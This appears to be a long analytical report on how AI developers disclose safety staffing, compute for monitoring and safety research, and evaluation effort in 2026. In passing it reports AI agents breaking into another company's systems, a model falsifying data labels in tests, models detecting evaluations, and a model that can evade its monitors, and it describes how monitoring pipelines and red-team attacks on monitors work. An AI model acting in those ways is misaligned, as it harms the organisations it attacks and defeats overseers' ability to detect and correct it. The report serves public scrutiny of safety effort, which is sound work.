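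Companies have understandable reasons not to publish safety headcounts. A developer with a strict definition of safety work would look worse than a rival with a loose one, though publishing the definition next to the number would reduce this problem. Managers might also relabel jobs as safety work to raise the published number, and an outside check would reduce that risk.

The columnist suggests that having to search LinkedIn for these figures is a sign that safety might not be the priority the companies claim. That inference is weak because none of the four companies provided a number. They probably differ in how committed they are to safety, but we can't tell from their silence which are more committed.

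A count of dedicated staff would be useful because shared responsibility has its own risks. At Anthropic, the number of people available to check training environments evidently mattered. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and the company could no longer filter or fix problems as fast as they appeared. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

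Staff who split their time between safety and product work may also neglect safety when a product is due. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he quit in February 2026, wrote in his farewell note of "pressures to set aside what matters most". He was describing the company in general, but an engineer with both a launch date and a safety task would feel such pressure. The total work done on safety could therefore shrink without any change in the organisation chart.

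### Anthropic's 150 product engineers

Anthropic declined to tell the columnist how many safety staff it had, but it has since published figures for staff moved to safety from other work. On 31 August 2026 it announced that it had "temporarily reassigned" part of the company to strengthen its defences. It had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. An undisclosed number of researchers had also moved from reinforcement learning and pretraining (the first and most general stage of training a model) to safeguards and security. Meanwhile, its product teams paused work on most new features.

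By Anthropic's own account, it began seconding 150 product engineers in early April, before it disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer, so most of the engineers had probably gone back before the disclosure. The secondment is easy to mistake for a response to the incidents because much of the August announcement was about changes made after the disclosure. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic "is seconding" the engineers, as if the move were just beginning.

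Anthropic did not give a total to compare the 150 with. They would be 6% of the roughly 2,500 employees it had in late 2025, or just under 3% of the 5,300 it had a year later. They must have been a larger share of its product engineers, and that share would better measure how much product work the company gave up. If all 150 spent three months on the project, they did about as much work as 38 permanent employees do in a year.

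Where the staff were sent matters as much as how many were sent. Reliability work generally keeps a service running and privacy work protects people's data, and any large software company needs both. Security is closer to AI safety, because a thief who steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Some of the project's security measures also help to contain the models. For instance, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which makes it harder for an intruder to take data out and for a misbehaving model to reach the internet.

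None of the three destinations is alignment research. Without a breakdown of the 150, outsiders can't tell how many worked on containing models and how many on keeping products running. Anthropic also concedes that the project missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The incidents it disclosed in July took place in one of those outside environments.

### The staff moves of November

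On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He also described further voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken in line with those principles. He calls these actions "first steps" and hopes to formalise them over time.

Press accounts of the essay disagree on whether the staff had moved. The most detailed, Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was now moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical team leaders. However, the article's headline and summary present the larger move as complete. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher,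 2026) says that Anthropic "plans to reassign" the additional staff. Scripps News reports only that the company was using a six-week delay in training its next model to move technical employees, and gives no number.

Mathur's distinction between the two groups explains most of the disagreement. The dozens had moved by the end of November, and the other 100 or more were still moving. A reader who took the headline literally would count people who might not yet have started their new work.

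The table sets out Anthropic's moves of 2026. The shares are rough calculations from the headcounts above, because the announcements came without totals.

| Staff moved | Number | Share of all employees | Duration | New work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineers, from April | Roughly 150 | 3–6% | Temporary; most teams finished by early summer | Security, reliability, privacy |
| Researchers, from April | Not stated | Unknown | Temporary | Safeguards, security |
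| Technical staff, before 30 November | "Dozens" | Probably under 2% | Not stated | Alignment, security, monitoring, safeguards |
| Additional staff, from 30 November | More than 100 | About 2% | Not stated | Alignment, security, monitoring, safeguards |

Adding up the rows would not give the number of people Anthropic moved to safety in 2026. Most of the April group had probably returned to their old jobs by the summer, and some people may have moved twice.

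How much safety work the November move adds depends heavily on how long it lasts. If 100 people work on safety for the six weeks of the training delay and then go back to their previous work, they contribute about 12 person-years, compared with 100 person-years every year if they stay. Scripps News links the moves to the delay, but that doesn't establish that people will go back when the delay ends.

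The November destinations are closer to AI safety than the April ones because they include alignment and model monitoring and leave out reliability and privacy, but they still mix research with security. Deutscher writes that the engineers would join Anthropic's "safety team", which suggests a single group, while Mathur writes that they are going to projects in four areas. Neither article reports how many people each area would get, which matters because adding a hundred alignment researchers would be very different from adding a hundred security engineers.

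Readers also can't tell by what proportion the move increased Anthropic's safety staff. Another 100 people would nearly double a staff of 119, the number Glass.ai counted in March, but would add only a fifth to a staff of 500. Anthropic had called Glass.ai's estimate materially too low, and the further it was below the true number, the smaller the relative increase announced in November.

There is a good case that the move was a sacrifice for Anthropic. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley lists the transfer of researchers from capabilities to safety among several sacrifices by the company. Pretraining and reinforcement learning teams make new models more capable, and a company that cared only about staying ahead would be reluctant to take senior people away from that work. But the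 sacrifice was probably smaller than usual in November, because Anthropic had already postponed pretraining its next model and some pretraining staff may have had less urgent work.

Outsiders can't confirm from the essay that anyone changed jobs. Amodei argues that AI companies should give independent auditors the kind of access employees have. Without such auditors, he writes in a passage that Deutscher quotes, it is "difficult for the public to trust what AI companies say about their safety". They could check his own staffing claims, for example, by asking which people had moved, what they now did, and whether they were still doing it six months later.

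### Security work and safety research at OpenAI

OpenAI also turned more of its attention to security in 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks, and that the incident added urgency to its "existing safety research and internal security work". He names these as two kinds of work, and a statement about staff should also distinguish between them. An engineer who leaves a product team to remove old permissions and patch servers has moved to internal security, not to research on why the company's agents attacked.

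Almost all the measures Brockman describes are for internal security. OpenAI uses its models to check new code for vulnerabilities, respond to security alerts, and search its systems for routes an attacker could take. It is also investing in basic controls, such as limits on what each account can reach. Brockman says the company is "investing significantly" in this programme, but his post contains no figures for staff or money.

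His description also shows why headcount may become a worse measure of security work. AI systems now assess almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them. OpenAI could therefore respond to many more alerts without hiring anyone, or move engineers back to product work while its defences improved. Something similar is happening at Anthropic, which says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mathur, Amodei said this number is representative of what AI-driven vulnerability searches are finding across the industry.

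## Statements about compute and money

When AI systems take over work that security staff used to do, part of a company's safety spending moves from salaries to compute. OpenAI gave a figure of 20% for safety compute in August 2026, and Anthropic gave figures of 6% and 12% that September. Each percentage had a different denominator, which many people changed or left out when they repeated the figures.

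### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

OpenAI published its figure on 18 August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates its monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". It requires this monitoring for two groups of workloads:

- all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol;
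- all inference with tools by Astra, a model that was then unreleased. OpenAI added this requirement after it concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

Tools let a model take actions, such as running code. The requirement doesn't cover pretraining, weaker models, models that work without tools, or customers' chats with Sol.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to review the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

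OpenAI added that the overhead "varies substantially" between workloads. It gave no range or reason, but because the monitoring is staged, the overhead may depend on how much work the detectors escalate. Suppose the detectors always add 2%, and an investigation takes twice as much compute as the work it examines. If the detectors escalate 9% of the work, the overhead is 20% (2% plus twice 9%). If they escalate 1%, it is 4%. False alarms would raise the overhead without catching anything more, so a high percentage isn't evidence of good monitoring.

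The 20% also applies only to inference, which is just part of a training run. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks are inference, but adjusting its weights afterwards takes further compute. If inference took 60% of a run's compute, monitoring would add 12% to the run's total compute.

### How the denominator changed

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* followed OpenAI in reporting that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of what it monitors, rather than to OpenAI's total. It also noted that OpenAI had not said what share of its total compute it monitors. However, it described the monitoring as covering all of Astra's inference, omitting the qualifier "with tools".

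Other articles changed the claim more. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gave the correct version, but its next sentence described "dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to policing other models. A fifth would be too high even for a cluster where the monitors watched everything, because they use about 20 units of compute for every 100 units of inference they monitor, which is a sixth of the combined 120.

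Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, described the commitment as "20% of research inference compute" in a post that thezvi quotes. thezvi first wrote of an extra 20% "for all monitored inference" and later shortened this to "20% of inference costs".

A hypothetical company shows how much these wordings differ. It uses 100 units of compute: 45 to serve customers, 25 for research inference, and 30 for everything else, including the monitors. It monitors 10 of the 25 units used for research inference.

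| Who worded it | What the 20% is a share of | Monitoring as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitored inference (10 units) | 2% |
| Mollick | Research inference (25 units) | 5% |
| thezvi, in the short version | All inference (70 units) | 14% |
| eWeek | A whole cluster (up to 100 units) | Up to 20% |

Mollick's version might be close to the truth, since his denominator and the company's would be almost the same if OpenAI monitored nearly all of its research inference. thezvi thinks the requirement covers "most of what counts", but he was judging which workloads are risky, not how much compute they use.

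The overhead as a share of all compute is the overhead multiplied by the share of compute that the company monitors. The 2% in the first row would be 1% if the company monitored 5% of its compute, and 6% if it monitored 30%. Outside estimates don't include the monitored share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic and three other developers use for AI R&D and for inference. Splitting OpenAI's totals into monitored and unmonitored work would require the company's own logs.

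An OpenAI employee who posts as roon responded to the news with "superalignment achieved". The joke refers to OpenAI's 2023 promise, which was also for 20%, but that was a share of a different total and was meant for research on aligning superintelligence.

### Is paying for monitoring a costly signal?

thezvi argues that, unless OpenAI is lying, its spending on monitoring should convince people that it takes the problem seriously. He also quotes a less flattering explanation from Joshua Saxe, who saw the company's pause in training as ordinary self-interest. Nobody wants to train models that hack their containers and expose the company to legal liability, Saxe wrote.

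His argument applies at least as well to monitoring. A developer with no concern for the public would still want to know within half an hour that its agents were attacking another company. The compute costs money, so the announcement is more than talk if OpenAI does what it described. But after July, a company indifferent to safety would also have had good reasons to spend much of the same money. Compute for research with no immediate commercial benefit would be stronger evidence of commitment.

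### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic's 6% and 12% figures describe how it allocates its compute. It published them alongside measurements of how much AI R&D is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. The 6% is safety's share of all AI R&D compute in the sampled week of July, and the 12% is its share of the compute for "AI-led" R&D. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, from the Israeli financial newspaper Globes, confirms both denominators.

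According to Scripps News, the AI model Claude "leads" a task if it can take the task from a high-level prompt to a finished result while a human mainly reviews and approves the work.

Together, the percentages imply an upper limit on the compute used for AI-led research. Suppose R&D used 100 units that week, including 6 for safety. Safety made up 12% of AI-led research, and that 12% can't have been more than 6 units, so AI-led research used at most 50 units, or about half of all R&D compute. If it used 25, then 3 of them went to safety, and the other 3 units of safety work came out of the remaining 75, a share of 4%. Safety's share would then have been three times as high in AI-led research as in the rest. Perhaps safety evaluations are easy to hand to agents, but the reason can't be determined from the percentages.

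Many readers saw a different claim in news reports. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg, reported that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This replaces R&D compute with computing resources in general, and safety research with monitoring. It also presents two separate percentages as a range, which implies that no type of research fell below 6%. But 6% was the average for all R&D, and AI-led research was above it, so the rest must have been below. Scripps News wrote that 6% to 12% of resources "are dedicated to safety monitoring", and the present tense makes one week in July sound like a standing policy.

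The word "monitoring" may have come from Anthropic's second measurement, of agent oversight. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, reports for Reuters that the company screens every action its agents take before it is carried out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) adds that a separate system, which checks records afterwards, flags one or two cases per thousand. These figures don't measure how much compute the monitoring took. The 6% covers work such as alignment research and evaluations. If Anthropic counted the screening of actions as part of running its agents, the 6% leaves out the kind of work that OpenAI's 20% measures.

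EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) repeats the 6% figure correctly but describes the 12% figure as the share of Anthropic's R&D compute used by AI-driven work. Soni, Globes and Infobae all describe the 12% as safety's share of AI-led research. EconoTimes is probably wrong, because the other three agree and published within about a day of the announcement, while it published five weeks later.

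Soni reports that Anthropic described its figures as conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If such work took 10% of R&D compute, a more generous rule would have produced a safety share of 16%. However, the rule covers only evenly split projects, and someone still had to decide which projects were evenly split and which leaned towards safety. The figures also depend on which week was chosen, and a conservative counting rule doesn't show that the week was typical.

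Epoch AI, an outside group, estimates that R&D accounted for about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If the same split applied in July 2026, the 6% of R&D compute that went to safety was about 3.6% of all the company's compute, well below the range that Bloomberg reported.

### Compute that moved

Altman has described a change in OpenAI's safety compute without giving its size. "We've shifted a lot of compute," he said in August, "not just to alignment research, but also to these new monitoring systems". thezvi quotes the remark in his account of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident. If the remark is true, OpenAI moved some compute to both. The amount could be almost anything, since "a lot" is as vague as "large", the word OpenAI used to describe its safety teams to Mint's columnist. Altman didn't say where the compute came from, so it could have been taken from other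 research or from chips left free by the pause in training.

OpenAI has been much more precise about how its use of GPUs (the chips that run AI models) changed after it restricted Astra to more secure environments on 7 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the allocation of GPUs to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week. The allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

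Those three percentages give a rough estimate of how OpenAI's compute was originally divided. If Astra-class models started with 100 units, they lost 59.2, and the other classes gained about 50. That gain was 17.2%, so the other classes started with about 293 units. Astra-class models therefore began with about a quarter of the compute analysed (100 of 393 units), and the total fell by about 2%. Most of the compute that a safety restriction took from Astra-class models went to other models.

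Some of that compute may have gone to safety research on those models. OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment workloads into the new environments first. But the published figures break compute down by model, not purpose, so they neither support nor contradict Altman's remark. A company can restrict a dangerous model without giving more compute to safety.

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that documented workweeks on Safety and Alignment rose by 77% from January to September, because of new hires and existing researchers who moved to this work. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company, and growth sped up after the July incident.

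Reporting a 77% increase in time spent on safety research is far more informative than calling a team "growing", but it doesn't give the starting level. If total research time grew by a fifth, safety's share could have risen from 10% to about 15%, or from 20% to nearly 30%. Better record-keeping could also explain part of a rise in documented work. To calculate the 77%, OpenAI must already sort its researchers' work by area, so it could publish safety's share of the total with little extra effort. The increase in people's time doesn't establish that compute for safety rose at the same rate.

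### Why the figures can't be ranked or added

| Who said it | Amount | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Level or change | Research or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Roughly 20% | Compute used by the monitors | Inference compute being monitored | "Current" estimate, no dates | Level | Monitoring |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | About 6% | Compute for safety work | AI R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Level | Research |
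| Anthropic, September 2026 | About 12% | Compute for safety work within AI-led R&D | AI-led R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Level | Research |
| Altman, August 2026 | "A lot" | Compute moved to safety | None | Not stated | Change | Both |

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Which is the larger share of total compute depends on how much of its compute OpenAI monitors, and OpenAI hasn't published that number. If safety research took 3.6% of Anthropic's compute, OpenAI's monitoring would match that share only if OpenAI monitored 18% of its own compute. If it monitored less, Anthropic's share would be higher. This also compares OpenAI's monitoring with Anthropic's safety research, and leaves out OpenAI's alignment research and whatever Anthropic spends on screening its agents.

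The percentages can't be added together. Anthropic's 6% includes the safety work in AI-led research, so a total of 18% would count that work twice. Altman's "a lot" overlaps with OpenAI's 20%, because he named the monitoring systems as one of the two uses of the compute.

What the compute can achieve depends on whether it is used for monitoring, which catches models that misbehave, or for alignment research, which tries to produce models that don't. roon wrote that monitoring is highly effective with today's models but that only alignment will work in the end. He pointed out that monitoring software has downtime and that people stop looking when they see too many false alarms. thezvi likewise regards monitoring as a second line of defence for when alignment has failed.

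A company might spend more on monitoring because its alignment work is going badly. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and Mollick took the cost of the monitoring as a sign that the problem was becoming serious. A company that uses more compute for monitoring may therefore be acting more cautiously, building more dangerous models, or both, as OpenAI probably was after July.

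### Phrases without numbers

OpenAI's August announcement also describes effort several times without giving a unit. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". This suggests OpenAI didn't consider the effort trivial, but the "cost" could be money, engineers' time or research that didn't happen. The delays are easier to check because the announcement gives the length of some, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release.

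OpenAI used the phrase "meaningful compute" for its monitoring and gave the 20% estimate in the next sentence, so readers can ignore the adjective. Without that estimate, "meaningful" could have meant an overhead of 2% or 50%.

OpenAI also wrote that it was "continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research". The statement would remain true if the amount stayed flat, but "continuing" implies that the company's earlier investment was aggressive too. thezvi disagrees, arguing that the whole industry had underinvested in alignment so badly that it was hurting profits. Without an amount, neither side can prove the other wrong.

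In February 2026, ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, rejected this, saying that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". He gave no number in that phrase, but a majority is more than half, so records could show that his statement was false.

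Chen's statement doesn't contradict the employees. Both would be right if, for example, the share of compute for long-term research had fallen from 80% to 60%. According to several people close to OpenAI, the company often refused compute to researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little to test an idea. That could happen even if most compute went to research of some kind. Chen's statement also doesn't show how much compute goes to safety, because long-term research at OpenAI includes work towards an automated researcher. Alignment could be a large or very small part of the total.

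### Dollar figures

These statements are hard to compare in dollars. OpenAI's August announcement has no dollar figure, and the sums it has publicised elsewhere, such as the Daybreak credits and the Foundation's grants, mostly pay for things other than the safety of its own models. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus also gave no figure for safety research.

The cost of OpenAI's monitoring, like its share of compute, depends on how much inference OpenAI monitors, which is unknown. If the monitored inference cost $1 billion a year, the monitors would cost about $200 million more. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson told The Register the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers. eWeek still expects the overhead to reduce margins. That may be right, but the effect on a company with OpenAI's costs could be anywhere from negligible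 to serious.

For Anthropic, an outsider can estimate weekly spending on safety compute by combining the 6% with the company's accounts. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $344 million a week. If R&D took 60% of this, as Epoch's estimates suggest for 2025, it cost about $207 million a week, and safety's 6% came to roughly $12 million. An R&D share of 50% to 70% gives a weekly safety figure between $10 million and $14 million.

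This estimate could be wrong for several reasons. Anthropic's total includes infrastructure as well as compute, its costs were rising quickly, and its definition of R&D may not match Epoch's. The calculation also assumes that safety researchers use chips of average price, so the true cost would be lower if they used older, cheaper ones. At $12 million a week, Anthropic would spend over $600 million a year on safety compute, not including salaries, but one sampled week is weak evidence for an annual figure.

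Salaries and compute are also becoming harder to separate, because researchers now use large amounts of compute through AI agents. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 in October 2026 at the prices it charges customers, up 62% in a month. At that rate, the total over 250 working days would be $600,000. Daily use at the 90th percentile was $23,000. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than its list price, and these figures are for researchers in general. Still, a safety budget based only on salaries would miss a large expense, and a September estimate of that expense would have been out of date by October.

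Some of the costs companies mention would never appear in a safety budget, because they are income the company gave up. When Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's record, Amodei answered with a list of his own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises the list, which includes a delay to the company's Mythos model, strict filtering of biological content, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that the items came at substantial cost to Anthropic, while Amodei concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of them. To price the delay, someone would have to estimate what Mythos would have earned in the meantime. The refusal to sell to Chinese companies also costs Anthropic revenue, but it restricts who may use its models and adds nothing to the resources for making them safe.

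## What model documentation says about safety effort

Developers describe their safety work at greatest length in the documents they publish about their models. These documents mainly cover what the company tested and what it found. They also contain some statements about testing time, staff and compute, usually within passages about results.

### What the documents are for

OpenAI describes its system cards as giving "safety metrics at launch", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The company updates some of those metrics after launch on a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub.

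A safety framework usually covers all of a company's most capable models. It sets out what the company will do if a model gains a dangerous ability, such as adding safeguards or pausing development. A risk report gives the company's assessment of the danger its models pose with their safeguards in place. To let METR review one of these, the Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic shared existing internal materials and answered written and spoken questions, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

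Companies have good reasons to concentrate on results in these documents. Someone deciding whether to let a model work on her company's files wants to know how often it deletes them, not how many people tested it. Safety work also carries over from one model to the next. If a team spends two years on a monitoring system that protects five models, it isn't obvious how much of that time each system card should report.

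Companies also have commercial reasons to leave out resource figures. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of compute allocation can reveal research strategy and could expose a new pretraining run to competitors well before the model's release. This is a better reason to withhold a detailed breakdown than a rounded total.

### The amounts in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long document published the same day, includes several statements about how much work went into testing and protecting the model.

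| Work | Amount stated |
|---|---|
| Tests for deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator | Three days, two of them with high-throughput access to the model |
| One of Apollo's tasks | 10,000 ordinary runs and 20,000 control runs |
| Simulated cybersecurity tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | 999 runs under two versions of the instructions |
| Attempts to hijack the model through text it reads, by the testing company Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks |
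| OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks | 54,218 tasks |
| Monitoring of customers' use of Astra with tools | "Significant compute cost" |
| Restricted use inside OpenAI before wider access | "An initial period" |

Most of the numbers count runs, meaning single attempts by the model at a task. A high count is useful when the behaviour is rare. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, or in 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 times for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A test with only 1,000 tasks would probably have found at most one serious case, and couldn't have distinguished the two models.

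The number of runs is a poor measure of how much a company spent, because an engineer can start ten thousand runs as easily as ten, and one run may use a thousand times as much compute as another. It also doesn't show how many people read the results. To estimate the cost of the 54,218 tasks, an outsider would need the average compute per task and the hours staff spent building the simulation and checking the flags.

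The two phrases at the bottom of the table give even less information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published with the card, repeats "significant compute cost" without giving a number. In an August blog post two weeks earlier, OpenAI had put the overhead of its internal monitoring at roughly 20%. It writes that the new system "parallels" the internal one, so the overhead may be similar, but customers use the model for different work.

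### Apollo's three days

The table's most informative statement about resources is the length of Apollo's testing period, because OpenAI also reports what Apollo thought the tests could establish in that time.

In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra did simulated research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In the 20,000 control runs, Apollo told Astra in the prompts that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra produced no false labels.

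The sample of 10,000 runs is large enough that, if the runs were independent, the true rate of falsification in this task was very likely between 0.1% and 0.3%. But Astra often detected that it was being tested. Apollo read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and found mentions of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, and more runs of the same test wouldn't reveal this.

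Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time. Someone who saw only the 0.17% figure would probably have found it reassuring. With more time, Apollo might have built tests that were harder for Astra to recognise, though it isn't certain that anyone can do this for a model this capable.

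Access to the model mattered too. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. A developer may learn less about deception from a three-week evaluation limited to the model's final answers than from a three-day evaluation that includes its reasoning.

Charnock and colleagues report that METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. That is about 15 working days for one person. Apollo would have matched that in three days with a team of five, but OpenAI's account of the tests doesn't give the size of Apollo's team. The two projects also had different aims, so even equal labour wouldn't make them equally thorough.

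### Experts without hours and days without dates

System cards can also make testing sound extensive by giving the number of outside experts. Sixty experts who each spent four hours testing a model would contribute 240 hours. Six experts who worked full time for two weeks would contribute 480 hours, but their number sounds much less impressive. The longer tests would probably also find different problems, because some attacks take days to develop.

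A system card should say when testing took place as well as how long it lasted. For example, a model might finish training on 1 June and go on sale on 1 September. If outside testers have it for three days in early June, the developer has almost three months to fix what they find. If the testers have it for the last three days of August, their findings can go into the system card but are unlikely to change the model unless the company postpones the release.

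Early test results, however, can become outdated if the developer keeps changing the model after testing. Apollo tested what OpenAI calls a near-final, representative version of Astra. Testing this late made the results more relevant to the model that customers received, but probably left less time to fix problems. A careful developer would want to test both early and late, and the total number of testing days doesn't show whether it did.

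The same trade-off applies to OpenAI's own tests. The company built several of its alignment evaluations after Astra had finished training. In one, a second model rejects an action that Astra has asked to take, and the test measures whether Astra tries to get around the rejection. Astra can't have learned to pass this specific test during training, so its perfect score is better evidence of a general habit. But if Astra had failed badly, OpenAI would have had to train it further or rely on other safeguards.

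### What frameworks commit companies to

Safety frameworks can commit a company to spend resources even if they don't mention a budget. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model like Astra even when only employees use it. OpenAI says it paused any work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements until that work complied. A rule like this obliges the company to spend whatever compliance requires or stop the work. It is in some ways a stronger commitment than a promised percentage of compute, since a company can spend that percentage and still leave a dangerous model unprotected.

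The strength of the commitment depends on how the company words the rule. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

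Much of the weakness came from wording that left decisions open. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps, including a pause in development. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Nobody can estimate how many people and how much compute a safeguard will need before the company has chosen it, so outsiders can't judge whether the company has set aside enough of either.

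The criteria closest to staffing concern internal oversight by a dedicated risk executive and an internal audit team. Both cost money, and their job is to challenge colleagues who want to release a product. The median score for having such an executive was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail, and it scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for the involvement of internal auditors.

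These scores rate companies' written frameworks, which may not match their practice. A company could have a powerful risk officer whom its framework doesn't mention, or its framework could describe an officer whom everyone ignores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a framework is where a company would record a lasting commitment to independent oversight, and most of these companies had not recorded one.

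Companies can also revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a log of its changes with reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it made a sensible correction or backed away from a commitment.

### What researchers ask companies to disclose

People who want far more disclosure do not always ask for safety budgets. Charnock and colleagues listed questions about models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research and the creation of training data. They suggest that companies could answer some of these in system cards and others in private reports to regulators. The questions cover the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, but not how many people work on safety or what share of compute they receive.

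Some of the questions concern resources. One is what proportion of internal inference runs on these models, averaged over the month before publication, a longer period than the week Anthropic used for its 6% figure. Another is roughly how many employees have access to the models and how senior they are. The answer would give the number of people who could misuse a model, which doesn't show how many work on making it safe.

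The most useful measure of safety effort may be the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. If a company makes 1,000 changes in a month and experts review 900, the share is 90%. If AI agents then help it make 5,000 changes a month and the experts still review 900, the share falls to 18%, even though the safety headcount hasn't changed. Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, when it produced training environments faster than it could vet them.

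Such a proportion can still mislead, because an expert can approve a change in ten seconds. Charnock and colleagues therefore also ask which review methods the company uses. They ask how it has stress-tested its safeguards too, for instance by trying to get a model to fool its monitors consistently. A company that has never tried this could be spending heavily on a monitor that doesn't work.

To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. They concede that companies would still face some risk, since a regulator might object to what it learned. They argue that developers benefit from finding such problems before they cause an incident.

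### David Robinson's account

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic about the company's culture. According to passages quoted by thezvi, he had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's current framework. He was also the lead writer of the Astra card, according to thezvi.

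Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes Robinson's job as linking the teams that built the models with the interested public. He was well placed, then, to know how the company turned test results into reports and how rushed the work was. He is not a programmer or data scientist, so his opinion on a technical question, such as whether a particular monitor works, carries less weight.

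His most direct comment on the reports is that OpenAI kept training and deploying dangerous models while publishing warnings about them. He said this in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). The Astra card supports the part about warnings, since it discloses that the model can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors and that its reasoning has become harder to monitor. thezvi thinks the card makes it obvious how badly things are going.

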